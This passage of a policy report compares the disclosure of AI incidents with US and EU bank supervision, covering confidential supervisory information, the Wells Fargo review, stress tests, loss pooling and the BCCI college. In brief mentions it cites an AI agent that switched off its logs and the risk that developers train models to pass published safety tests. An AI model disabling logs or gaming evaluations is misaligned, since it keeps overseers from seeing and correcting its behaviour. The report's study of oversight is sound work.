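NASA could have avoided some of this loss. The National Academies found that it could easily have published totals for more groups of pilots without risking anyone's anonymity, and that it should have planned for the release when it designed the survey.

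To protect anonymity, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing narrative text with categories broad enough to contain several reports each, and they acknowledge that this loses detail. There are so few frontier developers that a category might have to be as broad as "loss of control" to contain enough reports to conceal which company filed each one. Even a total can reveal how many incidents a company had. If only two companies contribute to it, each can subtract its own count to learn the other's.

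### When silence is informative

If a company refuses to disclose its record, people may reasonably suspect that the record is bad. According to the unravelling argument in economics, this suspicion will lead companies to disclose everything, even if no law compels them to.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He can withhold facts but can't misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. The buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, and suggests that the model could also apply to a regulated firm and its regulator.

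Suppose five AI companies have had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 incidents. Outsiders know these five numbers but not which company has which, and each company wants outsiders to think it has had as few as possible. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume that each has had four, the average. A company with fewer than four gains by disclosing its number. That raises the average for the companies still silent, so the company with four now gains by disclosing too.

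| Silent companies' incidents (illustrative) | What outsiders assume about each | Who gains by disclosing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | The companies with 0 and 2 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 6 | The company with 4 |
| 6, 8 | 7 | The company with 6 |
| 8 | 8 | Nobody, because outsiders already know |

This argument holds only if disclosure is free and outsiders know that each silent company has something to disclose. Consent would then hardly matter, because outsiders could infer the worst company's record from its silence.

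Disclosure can harm a developer by revealing trade secrets, helping attackers or inviting lawsuits. Suppose this harm is as bad for a company as having outsiders believe it has had 2.5 more incidents. The companies with zero and two incidents still disclose. For the company with four, disclosure would only lower outsiders' estimate from six incidents to four, which doesn't make up for the harm, so the three worst companies stay silent. If the harm were equivalent to more than four incidents, even the company with none would stay silent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a company can have an innocent reason for silence, which makes silence less incriminating for companies with worse records.

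Outsiders may also be unsure whether a company has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) concludes that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

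Suppose there are five more companies whose true records also average four incidents, but which have never searched their logs and so have nothing to disclose. The companies with 0, 2 and 4 incidents still disclose them, but those with 6 and 8 now stay silent, like the five that haven't looked. Outsiders assume that each of the seven silent companies has had about 4.9 incidents, the group's average, so the companies with 6 and 8 look better than they are.

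This kind of doubt is realistic for AI. Anthropic found its break-ins only by searching old transcripts, and a developer that had not searched could truthfully say it knew of none. Narrow reporting laws add to the doubt, because a company that files no report may have had no failures or several that fell below the reporting threshold.

When a company can leave a review silently, outsiders may not know that it ever took part. In Milgrom's model, by contrast, the buyer always knows that he is facing a salesman who could have said more. Suppose the original five companies join a review, and the two with 6 and 8 incidents leave before publication. The public sees only records of 0, 2 and 4, which average two instead of four. If there are also 15 similar developers that nobody invited, whose records average four, outsiders can't distinguish the two that left from the 15 that never took part. They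 would assume about 4.4 incidents for each of the 17, so the company with 8 would look almost average. In METR's pilot, a company could have read METR's private report on it before deciding whether to leave, though nothing suggests that any did so.

Naming every company at the start would show who took part, so people could ask why a company's results were missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers disclosing that a review took place without publishing its findings. The paper notes that this would keep reviews from being entirely hidden and might make developers more willing to take part, but outsiders could not judge whether a developer had fixed any problems. Letting companies leave silently may still be worthwhile if they would otherwise refuse to join, since even an incomplete review can uncover a dangerous fault.

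### What an overseer can still learn

A single published report can prove that a failure is possible. If one developer lets an evaluator publish that the developer's agent switched off its logs, no other developer can dismiss such a failure as hypothetical, even if many similar cases remain secret.

The report can also describe the mechanism, unless A redacts it. The FAA thinks ASRS reports may be very effective for identifying hazards, even though they are a poor guide to trends. In 2023, for example, an ASRS alert led an FAA office to confirm that two aviation charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern, which it could do without knowing how many pilots had noticed. The office said the charts should be corrected by October.

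Released reports also give a lower bound on the number of incidents. If an overseer receives six reports of severe incidents, each describing a different event, at least six have occurred. With a reliable denominator, the overseer can also calculate a minimum rate, but the true rate could be much higher.

Rankings of companies by their disclosed incidents are usually unreliable. Suppose one company discloses three severe incidents and another discloses six. If the first disclosed only 30% of its severe incidents and the second disclosed all of them, the first company looks safer but had ten. An overseer could avoid this mistake if each company had to report how many incidents it had withheld at each level of severity, even if it kept all the details secret.

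## How US bank supervisors keep findings confidential and compare banks

US bank supervisors avoid much of this distortion because a bank can't choose which failures its examiners see. Three federal agencies do most of the supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the rest. The agencies keep nearly all their findings confidential, and the banks must do the same.

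### What examiners can demand

Federal law lets OCC examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. Most insured banks must have a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are small and in good condition. The agencies can subpoena documents and witnesses, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination faces up to five years in prison.

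Dedicated teams of supervisors also monitor the largest banks continuously, Tarullo writes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* Most of what these teams tell a bank isn't legally binding, but the bank usually acts on it.

If developer A had been a bank, an examiner on its premises in January could have read the engineer's notes about the gap in the logs. But the engineer would first have had to notice the gap and tell someone or write it down.

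### Who controls the findings

The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) define confidential supervisory information (CSI) in section 261.2 as nonpublic information covered by Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act. That exemption lets agencies withhold anything "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" on financial institutions. CSI includes whatever the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in supervising, investigating or disciplining a bank, and anything derived from that material.

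Like California's exemption for AI incident reports, Exemption 8 permits secrecy but doesn't require it. The prohibition on disclosure comes from the Federal Reserve's own rules, which make CSI the property of its Board wherever the information ends up, including a bank's copy of its own examination report. If a manager quotes the report in an email, the quoted part is also CSI.

The rules don't count a document as CSI if a bank wrote it for its own business and keeps it in its own files, as long as it doesn't reveal CSI. A copy in the Federal Reserve's files is still CSI. So if A and B were banks, A's engineers could tell B's engineers that an agent had switched off the logs. They couldn't add that an examiner considered the fault serious, or that an examiner's questions had led them to it. A cautious lawyer might advise A to say nothing, because the definition of CSI also covers information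 merely "related to" the supervisor's work.

The main difference from the AI evaluation agreements, under which only the company had to consent, is that a bank needs the regulator's permission to publish even a favorable examination report. Anyone who wants CSI for a purpose the rules don't mention must show the Federal Reserve's General Counsel a "substantial need" that outweighs confidentiality. A bank that receives a subpoena for CSI must notify the General Counsel and decline to produce it unless the Board agrees or a federal court orders disclosure after giving the Board a chance to object.

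The Federal Reserve has much more freedom. It may disclose confidential supervisory information (CSI) at its discretion, subject to other laws, and may share it with the OCC, the FDIC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state bank supervisors without waiting for a request. Most other agencies must apply in writing and promise not to pass the information on without the General Counsel's permission. This second condition is a rule of originator consent.

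The table compares these rules with changes that the OCC proposed in August 2026.

| Who wants to see a bank's CSI | Federal Reserve's current rules | OCC's proposed rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's affiliates | Allowed for business purposes | Allowed |
| Its lawyers and auditors | Allowed when their work requires it | Allowed for US firms under a confidentiality agreement |
| Its consultants and technology suppliers | Allowed under a written agreement; the bank keeps a record | Same terms as lawyers and auditors; the bank keeps a log |
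| Other federal bank supervisors | The bank may share its own business documents if its Reserve Bank contact agrees | Allowed if the OCC doesn't object within 15 days |
| A possible merger partner | Needs permission | Allowed for a few partners under strict conditions |
| A non-profit that pools banks' findings | Needs permission | Allowed for anonymised, aggregated results |
| Another bank, to compare practices | Needs permission | Under consideration |

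### Legal privilege

The best account of why something went wrong at a bank is often a memo by the bank's lawyers. Legal privilege normally lets a company withhold such a memo from people who sue it, but the company can lose that protection if it shows the memo to an outsider.

Section 1828(x) of Title 12 of the US Code removes this risk for banks. During supervision, a bank can give privileged material to a federal banking agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority and still assert the privilege against everyone else. Banks and regulators have disagreed about whether examiners can insist on seeing privileged material, but the statute removes a bank's best reason to refuse.

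Section 1821(t) lets a federal banking agency pass privileged information on to another federal agency without waiving the privilege. The OCC could send the lawyers' memo to the Federal Reserve, and customers suing the bank couldn't argue that the transfer entitled them to see it. Neither section requires an agency to share anything.

METR isn't a banking authority, so an AI developer that gave it a similar memo would have no such protection. That helps explain why Anthropic's terms with METR allow redaction of legally privileged material. It also means an evaluator may never see the most careful analysis of a failure.

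### Penalties for disclosure

Federal examination reports cite a criminal law against converting government property to one's own use, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. Regulators have also imposed large fines and banned firms from consulting work. In 2016, for instance, the Federal Reserve fined Goldman Sachs $36.3 million for using and disclosing confidential supervisory information without authorisation. A former bank examiner whom Goldman had hired pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour after obtaining documents from a contact at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Examiners can go to prison for up to a year for revealing the names of a bank's borrowers without permission.

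Banks have reacted by sharing less than the rules allow. In *10 Key Takeaways from the Federal Reserve's Final Rule on CSI*, De Ghenghi, Guynn and colleagues say the threat of prosecution discouraged banks from sharing CSI even internally and with their own advisers. In 2020 the Federal Reserve said that disclosures made without criminal intent, including inadvertent ones, would not lead to prosecution under the property law.

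The criminal threat has since weakened. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's unpublished plans for payment rates did not count as government property under the same law. The OCC now proposes to remove the reference to criminal penalties from its rules, partly because of recent case law, although it could still refer an extraordinary case to prosecutors.

### The 2026 proposals

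The FDIC and the OCC both proposed looser rules in the summer of 2026 and stopped taking comments on 5 October. Less than a month before the OCC published its proposal, the banking agencies had announced a "coordinated approach" to handling sensitive examination information, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

OCC (2026) argues that its current rules put too much weight on confidentiality, making it hard for banks to run their businesses and for the public to hold the agency accountable. Most of the proposed exceptions address the first problem by letting banks show confidential supervisory information (CSI) to merger partners, contractors and candidates for senior jobs.

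The exception for non-profits is more useful for spotting shared faults. A bank could give CSI to a university, think tank or trade association, which would combine it with CSI from other banks and publish anonymised results. The bank and the non-profit would need a confidentiality agreement and a written description of a specific, time-limited project. The OCC's example is research on emerging risks from new technologies. But each bank would decide whether to take part, so the pooled findings could have the same selection problems as voluntary AI disclosures.

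The OCC would also permit disclosure of confidential supervisory information in an "anonymized anecdote" that doesn't reveal anyone's affairs, directly or indirectly. Such an anecdote would be similar to the February note that could have warned B about A's fault, though an AI developer would be harder to disguise than most banks.

The OCC has not decided whether to let banks show CSI directly to each other. If it allows this, it might require the bank to send it a copy within 15 days of each disclosure. The OCC worries that banks could pressure each other into disclosing, and that they would then be less candid with examiners.

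The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) describes a stricter rule that requires banks to get prior approval for almost every disclosure. The FDIC routinely approves many types of request, and admits that requiring approval for these seems to serve no significant purpose. It has not yet proposed an exception for pooled findings, but it asks who should receive them, whether readers could work out which bank a finding concerns, and whether sharing would raise antitrust problems.

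However, the FDIC would let the technology suppliers it examines share its findings about them with the banks they serve. A fault at one supplier can affect hundreds of banks, so this could warn the banks that need to know. An AI developer whose model runs inside many other companies' products is in a similar position.

Both agencies would also open up old records. The FDIC would generally let banks disclose information once it is 25 years old, subject to privacy and trade-secret laws. The OCC would release records of that age on request unless it had good cause to withhold them. This would help historians, but a 25-year delay is far too long for anyone trying to prevent a second accident.

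### How a horizontal review works

Supervisors compare banks mainly by collecting information from each one and analyzing it themselves. A horizontal review often begins when a failure at one bank makes supervisors wonder about the others. They write a common set of questions and document requests. Examiners at each bank collect the material and test whether the bank's controls work as it claims. A central team then compares the results and judges which practices are weak, typical or strong.

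Examiners send each bank a letter about its own shortcomings. The most important items are usually Matters Requiring Attention (MRAs), in which examiners identify a deficient practice and tell the bank to correct it. The letter is confidential supervisory information (CSI), so a bank doesn't learn what examiners told its competitors, but it may learn that its controls are weaker than its peers'.

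Supervisors can also publish guidance for the whole industry. After comparing how large banks planned their capital, the Federal Reserve issued a report in 2013 that described stronger and weaker practices without naming the banks that used them. A bank not covered by the review could read the report and recognise its own weakness.

The questions can act as a warning, as an examiner's question about gaps in the logs might have alerted B. This works only if somebody already suspects the fault, since a common questionnaire can easily miss a problem nobody thought to ask about.

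### The review after Wells Fargo

In September 2016 regulators revealed that Wells Fargo employees, often trying to meet sales targets, had opened about two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, told Congress that he had ordered a review of sales practices at all the large and midsize banks the agency supervised.

The review covered more than 40 banks. According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo not alone*, examiners looked at unauthorised accounts, incentive pay and other sales issues. Senior OCC officials received the conclusions in December 2017, and the banks received their final letters early in 2018. The agency had no plans to publish a report.

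Most of the first public details came from a consultant, Dan Ryan, who headed PwC's banking practice and had heard the OCC's findings in a briefing. He told American Banker in June 2018 that the agency had issued 252 MRAs to individual banks, an average of about six each. It had also issued five MRAs on industrywide problems, but Ryan would not say what they were. An OCC spokesman acknowledged that some banks had opened accounts without proof of the customer's consent. He said common causes included short sales promotions without adequate controls, poor procedures for opening and closing accounts, and isolated misconduct.

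A week later, Joseph Otting, Curry's successor, gave Congress more information in a six-page letter to senior members of two committees and then in testimony. The OCC had reviewed 500 million to 600 million accounts opened over three years and found about 10,000 unauthorised ones, according to American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses*. Otting concluded that the problem was not systemic. He also said that 250 issues was a small number compared with the roughly 4,000 his agency was tracking at any time, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

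The figures suggest that Wells Fargo was unusual. The OCC's total is about one account in 55,000, whereas Wells Fargo flagged 3.5 million of roughly 165 million accounts, or one in 47. But the true gap may be smaller, because the Wells Fargo figure counts accounts that were only potentially unauthorised and covers a longer period. The industry total also doesn't show how the cases were distributed. There could have been 250 unauthorised accounts at each of 40 banks, a minor problem for each, or 9,000 at a single bank, whose customers and investors would want to know. Outsiders couldn't tell which was closer to the truth, although the OCC could.

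Otting named no banks and said the OCC had taken no public enforcement action against any of them, according to RegReport's *Otting* (2018). The Economist's *Other American banks may have misbehaved as Wells Fargo did. Which ones?* reported that customers heard about the practices only if their bank refunded fees or closed an unauthorised account.

The banks learned much more, since each knew its own findings and presumably learned about the common problems from the industrywide MRAs. Consultants who worked with several banks could also pass on general lessons. Julie Williams, a former OCC official who advised some of the banks, said that the agency could compare their responses and press those that had changed less than their peers. Banks introduced new checks on sales, changed their bonus formulas and used mystery shoppers more. American Banker's *Credit cards draw regulators’ focus in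 review of unauthorized accounts* adds that many card issuers changed how they enrolled customers.

So the review probably spread lessons between banks, although nearly all the evidence comes from the OCC, the banks and their consultants. The secrecy mainly kept outsiders from checking whether the OCC had asked enough of the banks. The law didn't require all of this secrecy, since the OCC published the total number of unauthorised accounts, without naming a bank, once Congress pressed it. In 2017 it had already published a critical review of its own supervision of Wells Fargo, which found that examiners knew of 700 whistleblower complaints by 2010.

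### The argument over secrecy

Eight Democratic senators wrote that the OCC's silence left the public and investors unable to tell whether Wells Fargo's misconduct was an industrywide problem. Representative Stephen Lynch argued that the review created moral hazard by lumping good banks with bad ones, since a bank could misbehave without damaging its reputation. Art Wilmarth, a law professor, accepted that information about individual banks was confidential but thought the OCC should publish its general findings. His position seems the strongest, because publishing them would have done the banks little harm and let outsiders test Otting's claim that the problem was not systemic.

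Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, sees a wider problem of accountability. Congress has never specified how safe banks should be under supervision, and outsiders can't easily observe either the risks in a bank or what supervisors do about them. Senior officials have trouble monitoring their own examiners, and Congress and the public have trouble monitoring those officials. He thinks this makes serious failures, such as the one at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, likely to recur even under leaders who favour strong supervision. Publishing more information would help only partly, because the risk of failure can't be measured directly and outsiders would still have to judge whether supervisors had acted sensibly.

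Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, write that supervisors have used their discretion "mostly in secret, with few restrictions for over 160 years". They quote Randal Quarles, a former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, who said such discretion "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". But they value discretion because it lets officials respond flexibly to prevent crises without abandoning the rule of law. Their argument supports discretion more than secrecy, since a supervisor could keep wide discretion and still explain afterwards how it had used it.

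The OCC gives the main arguments for keeping findings secret in its proposal to reduce that secrecy. News of a weakness could drive away customers and start a run, which might destroy a bank that could have fixed the problem. Banks may also tell examiners less if they expect findings to be published, but this claim needs separate evidence.

Secrecy may also protect the examiners' judgment. The OCC worries that if merger partners relied on examination reports, banks might press examiners to soften them. It would therefore require a prospective partner to promise to do its own research and not to mention the CSI in any agreement. AI evaluators could face the same pressure if customers or investors began to treat evaluations as a seal of approval.

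### The 2009 stress test

During the financial crisis, US regulators published the kind of findings they normally keep secret. In February 2009 they began testing the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. Each company estimated its losses for 2009 and 2010 under the same two economic scenarios. More than 150 supervisors and economists compared and adjusted the estimates.

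On 7 May the regulators published results for each company, including its projected losses on different types of loan. In the worse scenario the 19 companies would lose about $600 billion. Ten of them needed more capital, $75 billion in all, including about $34 billion for Bank of America. The government had promised to supply capital to any company that couldn't raise enough from investors.

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied share prices in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*. They found that before the stress test results came out, investors had largely identified which banks would need capital but did not know how much. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than investors expected fell relative to the market.

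Later stress tests also seem to have given investors new information. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017), Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found unusually large price movements and heavier trading around the release of results, especially for riskier banks with more debt. They found no sign that the tests led analysts to do less of their own research. However, in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Glasserman and Tangirala found that banks' projected losses had become increasingly predictable from one year to the next, so the tests may have become less informative as banks got used to them.

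Publication can also change how banks behave. Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, warn that banks may choose investments to pass the test even if that makes them less safe in other conditions. An AI developer could likewise train a model to do well on a published safety test. Keeping the test secret makes this harder, but also makes it harder for outsiders to challenge the test. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed making its annual stress test more transparent, according to its list of *Regulatory Developments*.

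The 2009 results were easy to compare because the regulators used common scenarios and reported the results in dollars. They could also publish bad news more safely because the government had promised to provide capital if needed. Without that promise, the same figures might have started a run on the weakest banks. For an AI fault, the nearest equivalent to that promise would be a fix that companies could install before the regulator published the details.

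### Pooling losses through ORX

Banks also learn from each other without relying on supervisors. The Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX), founded in 2002, collects data on its members' operational losses, which come from events such as fraud, mistakes, system failures and lawsuits rather than from bad loans or falling markets. Members report each loss of €20,000 or more, with details such as the amount, dates, type of event, business line and region. ORX removes the banks' identities and shares the pooled data with members.

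Under the reciprocity rule, a bank must submit its own losses to receive other banks' data, which gives it a reason to join. METR's pilot largely lacked this incentive, because a company that left could still read the public report. Common definitions and quality checks are also important, since a bank might otherwise submit only its most trivial losses and still receive everyone else's data.

A bank needs this data because its own history contains very few large losses. Suppose that a typical bank loses more than €100 million in a single event once every 20 years on average, at random. It then has a 61% chance (e^(−0.5)) of seeing no such loss in ten years, even though it is still exposed to them. Sixty similar banks would together record about 30 in the same period.

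Even a pool may contain no example of the very largest losses, so analysts extrapolate from smaller ones. One common model assumes that, among losses above a threshold u, the proportion that exceed a larger amount x is:

P(loss > x) = (u / x)^α

The number α describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. A smaller α means very large losses are more common. If an analyst estimates α from k losses above the threshold, the standard error is about α / √k.

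Suppose the true value of α is 1 and the threshold is €1 million. Then one in every 1,000 losses above the threshold will exceed €1 billion. The table shows the estimates an analyst would reach if their value for α were one standard error too low or too high.

| Data (illustrative) | Losses above €1 million | Range for α | Estimated share above €1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bank | 5 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 1 in 46 to 1 in 22,000 |
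| Pool of banks | 500 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 1 in 730 to 1 in 1,400 |

The pool's estimate is good enough to plan with, unlike the single bank's, which is nearly useless. But the calculation assumes that all the banks face the same kind of risk, and a small retail bank can learn little from an investment bank's trading losses. A wave of lawsuits over one product can also hit many members at once, so 500 losses may contain less information than 500 independent events. Analysts therefore have to choose which losses are relevant and adjust for the size of the bank.

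ORX's loss data is better suited to estimating how often failures happen and how much they cost than to preventing a particular one. A member can learn that another bank lost €5 million in a system failure, but not which control to repair. The absence of near misses is a bigger limitation. A's fault in January caused no loss, so a pool with a €20,000 threshold would have left it out.

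## Colleges of supervisors for cross-border banks

A bank that operates in several countries answers to several supervisors, and each sees only part of it. A supervisory college is a standing group in which these authorities share what they know about the bank. Unlike a horizontal review, it combines several authorities' views of one bank.

### The BCCI college

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in more than 60 countries until regulators closed it for fraud in July 1991. Its main banking companies were incorporated in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, where they did little business, and its managers ran it from London. For years it also split its audit between two firms. *The Regulators* (1992), a chapter of a US Senate report on the bank, concludes that BCCI chose this structure to avoid regulation.

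Luxembourg's supervisor was responsible for BCCI, which did 98% of its business elsewhere. In 1985 it suggested that the Bank of England, which then supervised British banks, take over as lead regulator and make BCCI set up a separate UK company. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later told MPs, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." That December the Bank's examiners spent a week at BCCI's London offices. One official concluded that the Bank was already BCCI's main supervisor in practice, and proposed offering BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved its head office abroad.

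The college was a compromise between authorities that didn't want to supervise BCCI as a whole. British, Luxembourg, Spanish and Swiss supervisors formed it in 1987 and first met in April 1988, according to the Senate report. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1991), a Treasury minister gave the date as May 1988 and said BCCI's appointment of a single auditor, Price Waterhouse, had made it easier to monitor the whole group. Hong Kong joined in 1989.

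At the first meeting the supervisors discussed adding the United States to the college. Swaleh Naqvi, a senior BCCI executive, objected that a larger group would be unmanageable. He had a stronger reason to object, because BCCI secretly controlled First American, a bank in Washington, through huge loans to the supposed owners of that bank's parent company. The supervisors heard about BCCI's largest loans at that meeting but didn't examine them in detail or ask for a plan to reduce them. A year later Price Waterhouse told them that some of the largest borrowers weren't paying interest, but neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England called for any particular action.

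| Authority | What it knew | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of England (college member) | By the end of 1985, that BCCI's real head office was in London; by April 1990, that the auditors had found false transactions | Supported a rescue and withheld information from the Federal Reserve |
| Luxembourg's supervisor (college member) | That most of BCCI was beyond its reach; by April 1990, what the auditors had found | Pressed for a college, then agreed that BCCI could stay open |
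| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | By 1981, signs that BCCI might use front men to buy American banks | Failed to tell the Federal Reserve, by oversight |
| US Treasury | In 1985 and 1986, from the CIA, that BCCI owned First American | Failed to tell the Federal Reserve |
| Federal Reserve | In 1981, circumstantial evidence of BCCI's role in buying First American; in late 1990, evidence of the secret loans | Approved the purchase after false assurances; opened a full investigation in January 1991 |

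In April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank, BCCI, the auditors and the government of Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family had a large stake, then agreed on a rescue. Abu Dhabi would cover the losses, the auditors would sign the accounts, and all of them would keep the problems secret to avoid a run. The Bank's governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, told MPs that even a hint of trouble would be "the kiss of death" for a bank.

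The Federal Reserve had asked about the loans tied to First American. *The Regulators* found that the Bank of England withheld important information about the size of the loans, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. The Federal Reserve learned of the loans from Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney. People who deposited money in BCCI during this period didn't have the information its supervisors had.

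### What Bingham concluded

The British government asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate how UK authorities had supervised BCCI. He took evidence from more than 200 witnesses, and the government published his report in October 1992. According to the Chancellor's statement in Hansard (1992), Bingham found that the Bank of England had made mistakes but had not taken part in any conspiracy or cover-up. The Senate report was more critical, saying the Bank had "inadvertently become partner to a cover-up".

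Bingham thought the Bank had relied on Luxembourg for too long. He also criticised communication between supervisors, auditors and shareholders. The scale of the fraud surprised the Bank when Price Waterhouse reported on it in June 1991. Bingham believed the Bank would have known sooner if the auditors had spoken more plainly and the main shareholders had disclosed everything they knew. But he thought the Bank should have understood the warnings it did receive and followed them up more vigorously.

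His most important lesson was that the law should forbid banking groups from using structures that keep supervisors from seeing how a bank does business. He also wanted countries to share information better, since BCCI had grown partly in places where banking regulation involved "impenetrable secrecy", a phrase from his report that a minister quoted to MPs.

In that debate (Hansard, 1992), the Conservative MP Terence Higgins argued that BCCI should have had a single lead regulator. He thought the losses would have been far smaller if supervisors had refused the special arrangement. Anthony Nelson, the Treasury minister, replied that BCCI's structure had made it hard for any one authority to take charge, and he credited the college and the single auditor with helping to expose the fraud. The college's first two years seem to support Higgins, because its members heard serious warnings together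 but each could still expect another to act.

### The directive that followed

The European Parliament and Council (1995) responded with Directive 95/26/EC, which the FCA Handbook's glossary calls the *Post-BCCI Directive*. It required a bank to have its head office in the same country as its registered office, and required supervisors to refuse authorisation if a bank's close links with other companies or people would prevent effective supervision.

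The directive also widened the list of bodies with which supervisors could exchange confidential information. Member states could add the authorities that oversee auditors and liquidators, and those that investigate breaches of company law. Supervisors could also pass information to central banks, the overseers of payment systems and, in some cases, clearing houses. The recipients had to keep the information secret, and if it had come from another member state, they generally needed the "express agreement" of the authority that supplied it before disclosing it further.

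Auditors gained a duty to tell the supervisor promptly if they discover a serious breach of the rules, a threat to the bank's continued operation or a reason to refuse to approve its accounts. An auditor who does so in good faith doesn't break any duty of confidentiality to the bank. METR has no comparable duty or protection under its agreements with AI companies. If developer A's evaluator had both, it could have told a regulator about the January fault even if A had refused to let it publish anything.

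### How a college works

The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) set out how colleges should operate. The Committee is an international group of bank supervisors, and its principles don't override national law. Each college has a home supervisor, which oversees the whole banking group, and host supervisors, which oversee the group's operations in their own countries. The home supervisor designs the college, chooses its members and sets the agenda.

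Large banking groups often have a core college, made up of the few supervisors responsible for the riskiest or largest parts of the bank, and a universal college, which includes more countries but usually receives less detail. They are separated because members may share less as a college grows. However, the core college can leave out a country where the bank's operations are small for the group but large for the local economy. The Committee therefore advises home supervisors to consider a bank's importance to the host country when they choose members.

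Members usually sign a memorandum of understanding on what they will share and how they will protect it. They assess whether a foreign authority's secrecy laws are equivalent to their own and whether they can trust that authority in practice. The memorandum is usually not legally enforceable.

In normal times, members may exchange risk assessments, inspection findings, stress-test results, penalties, and the bank's plans for capital and cash. Core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year, and members can use calls and secure websites between meetings. The bank's managers may attend part of a meeting. To produce a joint risk assessment, the home supervisor typically shares its view of the whole group, asks each host supervisor about the bank's local operation, and revises its view in response. Some supervisors also inspect the bank together.

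For the biggest banks, a separate crisis management group leads the planning for failure. It usually includes the authorities that would have to rescue the bank or wind it down. The college handles supervision while the bank is healthy, but the Committee admits it isn't always clear when one group should hand over to the other. For banks without a crisis management group, the college plans who would do what in a crisis. Even a list of emergency contacts helps, because without one some host supervisors may learn of a crisis from the news.

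### What supervisors think of their colleges

The Basel Committee later surveyed home and host supervisors on how well the principles worked. Its *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) found that information sharing had improved since 2015 and that most home supervisors used some form of joint risk assessment. Home supervisors were generally more positive than hosts. Some hosts couldn't tell how much their contributions had influenced the final assessment and wanted a better explanation of how home supervisors chose college members.

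Legal limits remained a problem, though the Committee called some of them "real or perceived", so some supervisors may have been more cautious than the law required. They also hesitated to answer requests without a clear reason, which can be hard to give when looking for an unfamiliar fault, because the person asking may not yet know which details matter. Information on pay practices was among the least widely shared, although the American review after the Wells Fargo scandal had treated incentive pay as a main concern.

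The weakest results concerned crises. Most host supervisors said they had important or somewhat important information to offer, but most also rated their own contribution to crisis discussions as "limited" or none. Hosts who attended less than once a year tended to be less satisfied. These answers come from supervisors who run or attend the colleges, so they are better evidence of where members are dissatisfied than of whether colleges prevent failures.

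### The EU's current rules

Article 116 of Directive 2013/36/EU, the main EU law on bank supervision, requires the lead supervisor of a cross-border group to set up a college with the authorities responsible for the group's subsidiaries and significant branches in other member states. Supervisors from outside the EU may take part if all the EU authorities involved consider their confidentiality rules equivalent to the EU's. The lead supervisor decides who attends each meeting, but must keep all members informed of the main issues and decisions.

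Members of EU colleges also try to reach joint decisions on how much capital and cash the banking group needs. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, takes part in the colleges and can help settle disagreements.

Under Article 116, confidentiality requirements don't prevent members from exchanging confidential information within a college. Article 117 requires authorities to volunteer information that could materially affect another member state's view of a bank's soundness. If one authority refuses another's request, the other can take the matter to the EBA. The American AI laws put no such duties on officials.

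Article 53 requires supervisors, their former staff and the experts they hire to keep confidential information secret. They may publish it only in summary or aggregate form, so that readers can't identify individual banks. The main exceptions are for criminal cases and for civil or commercial proceedings after a bank goes bankrupt. Even then, information about third parties involved in rescue attempts stays protected. Supervisors may also publish stress-test results for named banks.

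Other articles require originator consent. Suppose the Swedish supervisor sends its Danish counterpart a report on a bank that operates in both countries. The Danish supervisor can use the report in its own supervision, but it needs the Swedish supervisor's express agreement before giving it to a supervisor outside the EU, a body that oversees auditors, or a parliamentary inquiry in Denmark. The Swedish supervisor can also limit how the recipient uses the report. An inquiry into why a college failed might therefore need permission from the authorities it was investigating.

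Outside the EU, the Basel Committee recommends that supervisors' agreements include a similar rule. An authority should consult the source and seek its agreement before passing information on. If a court or a law compels disclosure, the authority should promptly tell the source and try to keep the information confidential as far as the law allows.

Consent is harder to get when several authorities have contributed to one document. If six authorities contribute to a joint assessment and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to release it, the chance that all six agree is 0.9^6, or about 53%. The lead supervisor could remove material supplied by any authority that refused, but the reader would get an incomplete account and might not know what was missing.

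### The Baumeister ruling

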